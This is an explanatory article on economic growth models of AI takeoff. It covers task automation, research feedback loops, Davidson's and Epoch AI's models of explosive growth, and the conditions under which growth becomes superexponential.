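# Economic models of AI takeoff: how fast AI could change growth and work

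## Growth models and what takeoff means in them

Economic models of AI takeoff are sets of equations from the study of long-run growth. Researchers use them to ask how much artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up the economy, how soon, and what would happen to work and wages. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with some work to doing most of it, along with any acceleration in technology and output that follows. The models' results differ widely. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek, lists outcomes that range from a fall in the growth rate, through a permanent rise like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, to growth that keeps accelerating.

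Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, with nothing like that last outcome. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) put the rate at 1.75% from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing the trend much. Charles Jones of Stanford points out that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He still thinks an acceleration is quite possible, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

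Some people who study AI expect much faster growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) cites his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate that AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year has about a 50% chance of being developed by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. World output now grows by about 3% a year, a little faster than US income per person because population grows and poorer countries catch up. Davidson uses "explosive growth" only for world output growing by 30% a year or more.

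Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate turn into large differences in the level.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in fifteen years, while growth at the historical rate raises it by about a third.

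### Output from machines and people

A growth model starts from a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. The most common one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the weight on capital. In a competitive economy it also equals the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, the labour share, so α is about 0.4.

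Suppose the economy doubles its machines and keeps the same workers. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32%. Another doubling brings another 32%, so each machine adds less than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to their number. An economy that saves a fixed fraction of its income therefore cannot grow forever by building more of the same equipment, and needs A to rise as well.

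Economists measure growth in A indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. They call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP) growth. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points and labour 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP. Output per worker grows by 2%, faster than TFP, because better technology also leads to more investment in machines. Output per worker grows at the TFP growth rate divided by (1 − α), here 1.2 / 0.6. When output and technology both grow at constant rates like this, the economy is on a balanced growth path.

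Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so it covers anything from better machines to better management. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most past TFP growth in key US sectors to machines becoming more productive.

The formula above also has an assumption built into it about how easily machines stand in for people. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula sets σ at exactly one, which keeps the income shares of capital and labour constant however much capital piles up. A more general version lets σ vary:

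Y = A·[α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Take an economy where capital, labour and output all start at 1 and α is 0.4, and then multiply its capital by a thousand.

| σ | Output afterwards | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.67 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 16 | 60% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 176 | about 5% |

With σ at 0.5, output could not exceed 1.67 even with infinite capital, because scarce labour limits it. With σ at 2, capital can drive growth on its own and labour's share of income dwindles. In a later version of the same review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as placing σ between capital and labour at or below one today. For them, the central question about AI is whether and when it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

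### Tasks that machines take over one by one

Machines replace people at some tasks and not others, a difference that a single number for "how well machines replace people" hides. The economist Joseph Zeira proposed a model of this in 1998. In Zeira's model, output comes from many tasks, and one unit of labour can produce one unit of any task. Once someone invents a machine for a task, a unit of capital can do it instead.

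Zeira combined the tasks with σ equal to one. The result has the same form as the first formula above, but α is now the automation share f, the fraction of tasks that machines perform. Growth in output per worker is then TFP growth divided by (1 − f). If TFP growth stays at 1.2% a year, raising f from 40% to 70% raises growth in output per worker from 2% to 4%, and raising f to 90% brings it to 12%. Automation speeds up growth in this model because machines, unlike people, can be built from output and then used to produce more of it, and this loop gets stronger as machines perform more of the tasks.

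People have been automating tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so Zeira's model implies that both growth and capital's share of income should have risen all along. But both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested one repair to the model, in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, so f stays constant.

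Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, proposed another. They made the tasks complements, with σ below one:

Y = A·[f·(K/f)^ρ + (1−f)·(L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour over the rest. The tasks that still need people become weak links, meaning essential tasks whose slow progress holds back output however cheap everything else gets. If σ is 0.5 and capital is unlimited, output cannot exceed A·L/(1−f)². That ceiling is 4 times A·L at f = 50%, 16 times at 75% and 100 times at 90%. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling substantially because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, but only full automation removes it.

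This version fits history better. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling in the example rises by about 2% a year, indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks was automated each year. Growth settled at a steady rate and labour kept around two-thirds of income, even as the fraction of tasks left to people shrank towards zero. If tasks are complements, then, a century and a half of automation is consistent with 2% growth. This does not settle what happens if the pace of automation changes, or if machines take over every task.

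### Where new technology comes from

So far A has simply grown, for no stated reason. Early attempts to explain it with research had an awkward implication: more researchers meant permanently faster growth. The number of researchers in rich countries rose enormously over the twentieth century and growth did not speed up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out the mismatch and offered a modified model, which most of the work on AI and growth still uses in some form:

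dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the amount of new technology that arrives per year.
- L is now the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. Below 1 they get in each other's way, for instance by making the same discovery twice.
- β measures diminishing returns to research: how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

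Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is above zero, that rate falls as A rises unless the number of researchers grows to make up for it. On a balanced growth path, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. That workforce can't grow faster than the population in the long run, so Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

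The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. It is roughly the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that r is about 1/3.

Suppose technology starts out growing at 2% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. At that rate it doubles in 35 years, but each further 1% then takes eight times as many researchers as at the start. The number of researchers therefore has to grow by 6% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. If the number stays fixed, the first doubling takes about 117 years and the next more than 900. These two times depend on a guess about λ and β, because Bloom and colleagues could estimate their ratio but not each value separately. With λ = 1/3 and β = 1, the first doubling with a fixed number of researchers would take 50 years, but holding growth steady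 would still require eight times as many researchers by the time technology doubled.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

AI enters this equation through L. Suppose that computers do the research, and that their number grows in proportion to output, which itself grows with A. Then A appears in the equation twice, once as the obstacle and once as the source of more researchers. Leaving out constants, the equation becomes

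dA/dt = A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β

The outcome depends on whether p is below, equal to or above one. In the three cases below, the equation is scaled so that technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. The growth rate at each date is in brackets.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 2.3 (1.3%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.1%) | 6 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
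| 99 | 4 (1%) | 7.2 (2%) | 10,000 (200%) |

When p is below one, technology improves forever but at an ever slower rate (subexponential growth). When p is exactly one, growth is exponential, with a constant rate. When p is above one, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage rate keeps rising. In the last column, the growth rate takes 50 years to rise from 2% to 4%, another 25 to reach 8%, and about 18 more to pass 30%. The solution reaches infinity in year 100, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

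Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. The useful question is whether the economy could follow a path toward infinite output for a while, until a shortage of land, energy or something else slows growth. A model no longer describes the world when it reaches a singularity, but that is only weak evidence against the earlier part of its curve.

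Superexponential growth also need not end in a singularity. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. In their model, full automation of goods production leads to a Type I explosion if technology improves at a steady rate. A Type II explosion can occur when machines also take over research.

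The condition p > 1 is the same as λ > β, or r > 1. If r is 1/3, the economy-wide estimate, automated research on its own would leave growth slowing down. Particular technologies may have a much higher r, and AI software has drawn the most attention. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold for AI systems that improve AI systems. Progress fades if r is below one, continues at the same pace if r equals one, and accelerates for as long as r stays above one.

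### From Good's machine to a growth equation

The idea that machines might improve themselves is much older than this algebra. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that people would be left far behind.

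That conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. In the p = 0.5 column above, every generation of technology helps produce a better one, but growth still slows. Good's argument needs a further claim about how the difficulty of each improvement compares with the help from the previous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, moved the discussion in this direction by reframing Good's passage as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment".

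Aghion and colleagues then wrote Good's intelligence explosion as a growth equation. They applied the formula for dA/dt above to the productivity of cognitive tasks alone and got an explosion only when p is above one. They also asked how runaway intelligence would affect the rest of the economy, a question Good had not asked. If physical tasks are essential to production, the direct effect on output could be modest. Output would then explode only if the superior intelligence could keep finding ways to make physical work more productive, and natural laws may limit that.

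A single equation with one exponent is a crude model of an AI laboratory. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) that AI progress depends on both computing hardware and software, each with its own research effort and diminishing returns. Newer models track the two separately, but their results still depend on whether the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

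### Takeoff and how to measure it

People worried about risks from AI took up growth economics partly to check their own expectations. Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which had to decide how much to spend on those risks. Strong reasons from growth theory to expect 3% growth until 2100 would have counted heavily against Cotra's forecast, but Davidson found none.

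The other motive is that speed determines how long institutions have to respond. A fast takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs and do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also gives other countries and companies less time to catch up with the leader. Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up threats more than defences. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

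Writers have used "fast" to mean very different things. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, cited by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any world growth in modern economic history.

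Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares this definition with past doubling times. World output took about 223 years to double around 1820, 33 years around 1913 and 19 years around 2019. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the one before. Since 1913, doubling times have shortened less, and at one point they lengthened. A drop straight from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling would be sharper than any of these changes, though AI Impacts finds that jumps of that size probably occurred in prehistory, around the spread of farming.

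Davidson also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. He measures the capabilities takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. One of his measures of the impact takeoff is the time world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay the impact takeoff by years. In his model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Growth statistics may therefore change little until well after AI systems have become capable of serious harm.

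## The case for explosive growth from AI workers that can be manufactured

For most of history, populations grew when food production did. Since about 1880, families in richer countries have had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer brings extra workers. An economy can turn its savings into machines but not into people, which is why each additional machine adds less to output than the last. The case for explosive growth is that AI could remove this limit. If firms can buy computers or robots that do whole jobs, an economy can add labour by investing, just as it adds factories.

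The strongest form of the argument requires machines that can do essentially all the work people do, at a price well below the value of that work. It does not require superhuman AI or faster invention.

### Output in proportion to capital

Start from the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), and suppose the economy can build AI workers for c dollars each. It puts a fraction α of its capital into ordinary equipment and the rest into AI workers. Leaving out human workers for simplicity, output is

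Y = A·(αK)^α·((1−α)K/c)^(1−α)

K now appears twice, and its exponents add up to one. Everything else is constant as long as technology and the price of an AI worker stay the same, so economists fold it into a single number and write

Y = A·K

In the ordinary economy, doubling the machines raised output by only 32%, because the same number of people had to run them. When AI workers can be manufactured, doubling capital doubles output, because the new capital includes workers to run the new equipment.

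The A in this equation is output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then

dK/dt = s·A·K − d·K

and both capital and output grow at the rate s·A − d.

Suppose capital is worth three times annual output, roughly the ratio in rich countries today, so A is 1/3. The economy saves 25% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If it produces 100, it has capital of 300. It invests 25, of which 15 replaces worn-out machines, and ends the year with capital of 310. Output grows by 3.3% that year and every year after, without any new technology.

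That growth never fades, but it is hardly explosive. A faster rate needs more saving, or capital that produces more relative to its cost.

| Capital-output ratio | Growth if the economy saves 25% | Growth if it saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 66% |

Full automation removes the diminishing returns to capital. Growth then depends on how quickly capital can reproduce itself, and may not reach 30%. If technology (A) also keeps improving, growth becomes superexponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

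### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that speed from the price of an AI worker. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They held technology fixed, gave labour a weight of 0.7, and used US figures of $70 trillion in capital and 165 million workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

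To estimate c, they started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would need about $15,000 of hardware. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough for explosive growth.

In their example, capital produces about 1.5 times its own value each year, a capital-output ratio of two-thirds. The same formula gives growth of 13% if an AI worker costs $50,000, and 6% at $150,000. They also assumed that capital wears out at far less than 30% a year. AI chips go out of date quickly, and if all the capital in the example lost 20% of its value each year, growth would fall to about 10%. Physical jobs would need a robot as well as a computer. However, their assumption that hardware would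 never get cheaper is conservative. They found that delays of a few years between investing and having the new workers reduce the growth rate only slightly.

Trammell and Korinek argue that if someone can build robots that do all human work, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, however expensive they are at first.

Automated research adds a second feedback loop. With returns to research (r) of about 0.32, this loop is too weak to accelerate growth by itself, but it can when machines also handle production. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote output as A·K^γ, where A is productivity, K is capital, and γ is 1 if copying every factory and worker doubles output. Growth accelerates when γ + r is above 1, so γ only needs to exceed about 0.68. At γ = 1, doubling both capital and accumulated research multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5.

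This second loop starts slowly, though. In the economy above, which grows at 3.3%, growth would take roughly half a century to reach 30% if research effort rose with output at r = 0.32. Anyone who expects explosive growth sooner is assuming cheap AI workers, or returns to research well above the economy-wide estimate.

Land and minerals would remain scarce even if labour became abundant. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land's share of income fixed at 5%, growth eventually stops accelerating and settles at the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1.2% a year would then support growth of 24% a year. With capital's share at 33%, the same progress supports growth of 1.8%.

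### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Davidson argued in 2021 that the world economy had already been through a similar loop. Before 1880, more ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. If every 100 new ideas let the population double, the first 100 might take 3,000 years, the second 1,000 and the third 300, because more people would be looking for them each time. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Then people stopped having more children as they got richer, and growth in the leading economies levelled off. AI workers would restore the loop, because extra output could buy more of them.

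Davidson relied partly on work by his colleague David Roodman. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE:

growth rate of y = k·y^B

Here y is world output, k sets the scale and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The equation has a finite-time singularity, like the p = 1.5 case in the previous section. Roodman added random shocks, so that an epidemic or a change in climate could delay progress. Most of the historical data fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted distributions. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Its median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

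Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He thought output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on. Either way, the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Extrapolations of this kind have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of equation to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s.

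Davidson saw the same flaw in using Roodman's model to describe the present. The model assumes that population rises with output, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. Models of this type typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year. When Davidson anchored the forecast to recent growth of about 3.5%, explosive growth arrived about 40 years later, and he gave this version more weight. The 2043 date is therefore a poor forecast for the economy as it is, and is more useful as a guide to what could happen if labour started to accumulate again.

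The strength of this evidence depends on whether the ideas loop drove past growth. Output figures for the ancient world are very uncertain, and most papers on long-run growth describe a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's model underestimates growth in that period, which supports the single-change view. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the loop in five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. This is suggestive, but a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120.

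### Davidson's objections and odds

Davidson gave little weight to some objections. One is that no large economy has grown by anything like 30% a year, and even China's catch-up growth never stayed above 10%. But the 3% growth of 1900 would have looked just as unprecedented to someone in 1400. Another is that research has diminishing returns, but the models that predict explosive growth already include them.

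Davidson took the lack of early signs more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for whether information technology was pushing the US economy towards explosive growth, using data up to 2014. Five indicated that it was not, and the other two suggested that explosive growth would not arrive until about 2100. Davidson thought these results made explosive growth before 2040 less likely, but he hardly changed his estimate for the second half of the century.

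Essential tasks that resist automation could also hold growth back, as could slow experiments, mining and transport, or regulation. He thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. His main reasons were that governments and firms would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks, and that it might be enough for one country to do so. He also noted that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year.

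Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 had a probability of more than 10%. He got this lower bound by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one-third that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was higher, at about 30% in the full report and around 25% in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021). He thought stagnation was more likely, with a central estimate of about 40% that world output would be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100.

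Economists were far more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, they forecast on average that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and each thought growth was at least 90% likely to stay below 5%. The survey included a reminder of twentieth-century growth but nothing about advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all the work.

### From computing power to automated work

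The 2021 report left open how quickly AI would become able to replace workers. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) modelled this. It built on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that could do what people do.

Progress in the model is growth in the effective compute of the largest training run:

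effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32, which leaves a 10,000-fold gap to cross during takeoff. He thought a gap of between tenfold and a hundred-million-fold was plausible.

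Investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks and people recognize its value. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Total spending on chips doubles every three years, and research spending on hardware and software rises quickly.

AI then begins to speed up its own development. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in production and in hardware and software research. Automating half of the tasks in the economy multiplies output by two to eight, depending on how many AI systems run and how much the remaining tasks limit output. A richer economy spends more on chips, and faster research makes each chip more useful, so AI automates the next tasks sooner.

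| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, growing investment only | 8 |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The simulations gave an 80% range of roughly 0.8 to 12.5 years for the length of the transition. Their median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. World output was doubling every 2.4 years two years before that point, and every 0.7 years one year before it. Davidson considered these growth figures too high, because firms in the model deploy each new system without delay. The model also did not treat training data as a separate input, and he called its assumptions about investment "hacky". After adjusting for such limitations, he kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance that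 the transition would take more than 20 years.

Some of these assumptions can now be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts a review by John Crox, who compared them with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that amounts to growth of about 140,000-fold, compared with the 600-fold they expected.

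Most of the error was in software. Davidson had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was around 200%. He had called the assumption conservative, since most measurements in particular fields already showed faster progress. When Crox put the new figures into the model, the date for full automation of cognitive work moved to 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likewise reports dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

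If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in about four years, even without extra acceleration from AI. But these checks cover only how fast the inputs grew, not whether 10^36 operations is the right requirement or whether the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is close to 10,000-fold. Those two guesses affect the speed of takeoff more than any of the model's other inputs.

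### Nine objections to explosive growth

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. The first two, described above, concern the price of AI workers and the combined returns to capital and research. The third is that a large one-off gain counts as fast growth if it happens quickly. For instance, if automating half the economy's tasks took five years, Davidson's twofold to eightfold rise in output would mean growth of 15% to 52% a year for that period.

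Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as world output exceeding its highest previous level by 30% within a year, so that a rebound from a disaster wouldn't count. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were "about even", but warned against putting much confidence in that estimate.

They considered regulation a serious obstacle. Governments could restrict the training or use of AI systems, which might keep growth well below 30%. But the restrictions would have to last and apply worldwide, even as the rewards for breaking them grew and the cost of training fell. Whether governments could manage this depends on politics, which growth models don't cover.

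Many of the other objections lacked numbers. Land, energy and physical limits must constrain growth at some point, but critics rarely showed that these limits would keep it below 30% a year. Some people will always prefer a human teacher or musician, but that preference could stop explosive growth only if it covered a large part of what people buy, even when AI could do the same work flexibly and well. Erdil and Besiroglu remained uncertain about how fast automation could happen and how much superhuman abilities would be worth.

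Their arguments mainly show that explosive growth is hard to rule out. Giving it a 50% chance also requires a judgement about how soon AI could replace people across the whole economy, and the models simply assume that it can.

### GATE and the surprise of partial automation

Epoch AI's next model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), tried to combine the engineering of AI with its economics. It has three connected modules. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation, measured by the fraction of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each. The third calculates output from human labour, AI labour and capital, and reinvests part of it in AI.

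Davidson assumed a path for investment. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the path to get the most value from consumption over time. By default, the planner knows how AI will develop, and people whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. The model's default σ between tasks is about 0.6, so scarce human work does limit output. Potlogea and Ho had expected it to limit output more, but growth usually still accelerated greatly when they made tasks even harder to substitute. Whether they underrate such bottlenecks is one of the main disputes about takeoff.

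They then added three things that might calm the model down:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones.

With all three included, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks and still became explosive at around full automation.

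GATE's default results do not fit the world so far. Its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. World labour income is around $50 trillion a year, so enormous spending makes sense to a planner who is sure that AI can take over most of the work. The first two of the three changes lowered the figure only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap and took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model, since real investors don't know what the planner knows. The default run also has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

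GATE leaves out regulation, legal liability and public resistance, and assumes that firms adopt AI systems as soon as they work. It also doesn't model robots separately, although AI needs them for physical jobs. These frictions should matter most while people still do much of the work, which is when the model's growth rates are most surprising. The model's simple treatment of consumer demand also leaves little room for spending to shift towards services that improve slowly. Potlogea and Ho present the results as qualitative, and argue only against near-certainty in either direction, such as putting the probability of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

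Other omissions make the model too cautious. GATE has no productivity growth outside AI. It also has no realistic way for AI to improve rapidly through software alone, because that would require the whole simulated economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. Some AI researchers therefore consider the model far too conservative.

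## The case that automated research makes growth keep accelerating

Automated research did little by itself to speed up growth in the models above. Across the whole economy, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about a quarter, so each round of progress adds too little to the next for growth to keep accelerating. But that figure is an average across very different fields. Research has had far higher returns in chip design than in crop science, and progress in one field often speeds up work in another.

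In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled these connections as a network of research sectors. They found that growth can become superexponential when AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector, long before it replaces most workers. In their title, "explosive" describes any growth whose rate keeps rising, so crossing this threshold does not mean that output grows by 30% a year.

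### Two technologies that help each other

Good's self-improving machine is the simplest case. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the software research. Better software then means more AI researchers, and leaving out constants,

growth rate of S = S^(λ−β)

As before, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Now add a second technology, H, the computation that a dollar of hardware provides. Each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, but each also helps research on the other:

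growth rate of S = S^(−βS)·H^(φS)

growth rate of H = H^(−βH)·S^(φH)

The two β terms measure diminishing returns in each field. φS measures how strongly better hardware helps software research, and φH how strongly better software helps hardware research. Growth keeps accelerating if

βS·βH < φS·φH

To see why the terms multiply, suppose βS is 1, βH is 0.2, and both φ terms are 0.5. On its own, each technology would grow more slowly as it advanced. But if hardware improves by 10%, software research speeds up until software is about 5% better than it would have been, at which point the added difficulty of improving it further cancels the boost from better hardware. Software that is 5% better then improves hardware by 0.5/0.2 × 5%, or 12.5%. The original 10% improvement in hardware has led to one of 12.5%, which starts the next round.

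If both φ terms were 0.4, the same 10% gain would lead to a further gain of 8%, then 6.4%, and so on. Hardware would end up about 50% better, and the acceleration would die out. Two fields with diminishing returns can therefore accelerate together, but only if the spillovers between them are strong enough.

### Where automation comes in

That help is stronger when AI does more of the research. Better software lets an AI worker run on less computation, and better chips provide more computation per dollar, so a fixed budget can run a number of AI workers proportional to S·H. If AI performs a fraction fS of the tasks in software research, and tasks combine with σ = 1, 10% more AI workers raise effective research effort by fS × 10%.

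With λ set at 1, this makes φS equal to fS and φH equal to fH. Software also helps its own research now, so its diminishing returns shrink from βS to βS − fS. The same happens to hardware. The condition becomes

(βS − fS)·(βH − fH) < fS·fH

Multiplying out the left side produces another fS·fH, which cancels the one on the right. Dividing what remains by βS·βH, and writing r for 1/β, gives

fS·rS + fH·rH > 1

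The condition now uses a sum across sectors instead of products. Each sector's term is the fraction of its tasks that AI performs, multiplied by its returns to research.

### Output that pays for more machines

So far the budget for AI workers has been fixed. In the full model it grows with output, because a richer economy can spend more on chips. Without AI, extra research spending cannot add many researchers, because the number of people who can do the work is limited. AI workers remove that limit, as they did for production in the previous section.

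This adds two routes back to the AI workforce. AI workers can produce goods and services directly, or they can do research that improves technology in the rest of the economy. Both raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI workers. The complete condition for superexponential growth is

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

The letters Y, S, H and A stand for production, software research, hardware research and research in the rest of the economy. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's share, 1 − α, is 0.6.

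The production term is fY, without the labour share, because of investment. If the effective workforce grows by 1%, output at first rises by only 0.6%. The extra income then pays for more equipment, and once equipment has caught up, output is 1% higher. The last term is divided by 1 − α for the same reason. Better technology leads to more investment, so output eventually rises by more than technology does.

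The sum adds up all the ways that a 1% larger AI workforce helps to pay for or improve AI workers. If the total is more than 1%, the next round is bigger than the last. Davidson and colleagues state the same condition in terms of money, saying that a dollar spent on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

### How much research has paid off in different fields

The values of r for hardware and for ordinary research come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared how fast a technology improved with how many researchers worked on it. The paper counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

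"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that output per researcher was falling in almost every area it examined. Keeping up the doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Diminishing returns in this field are milder than that figure suggests, because the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times in that period, while chip density doubled about 21 times.

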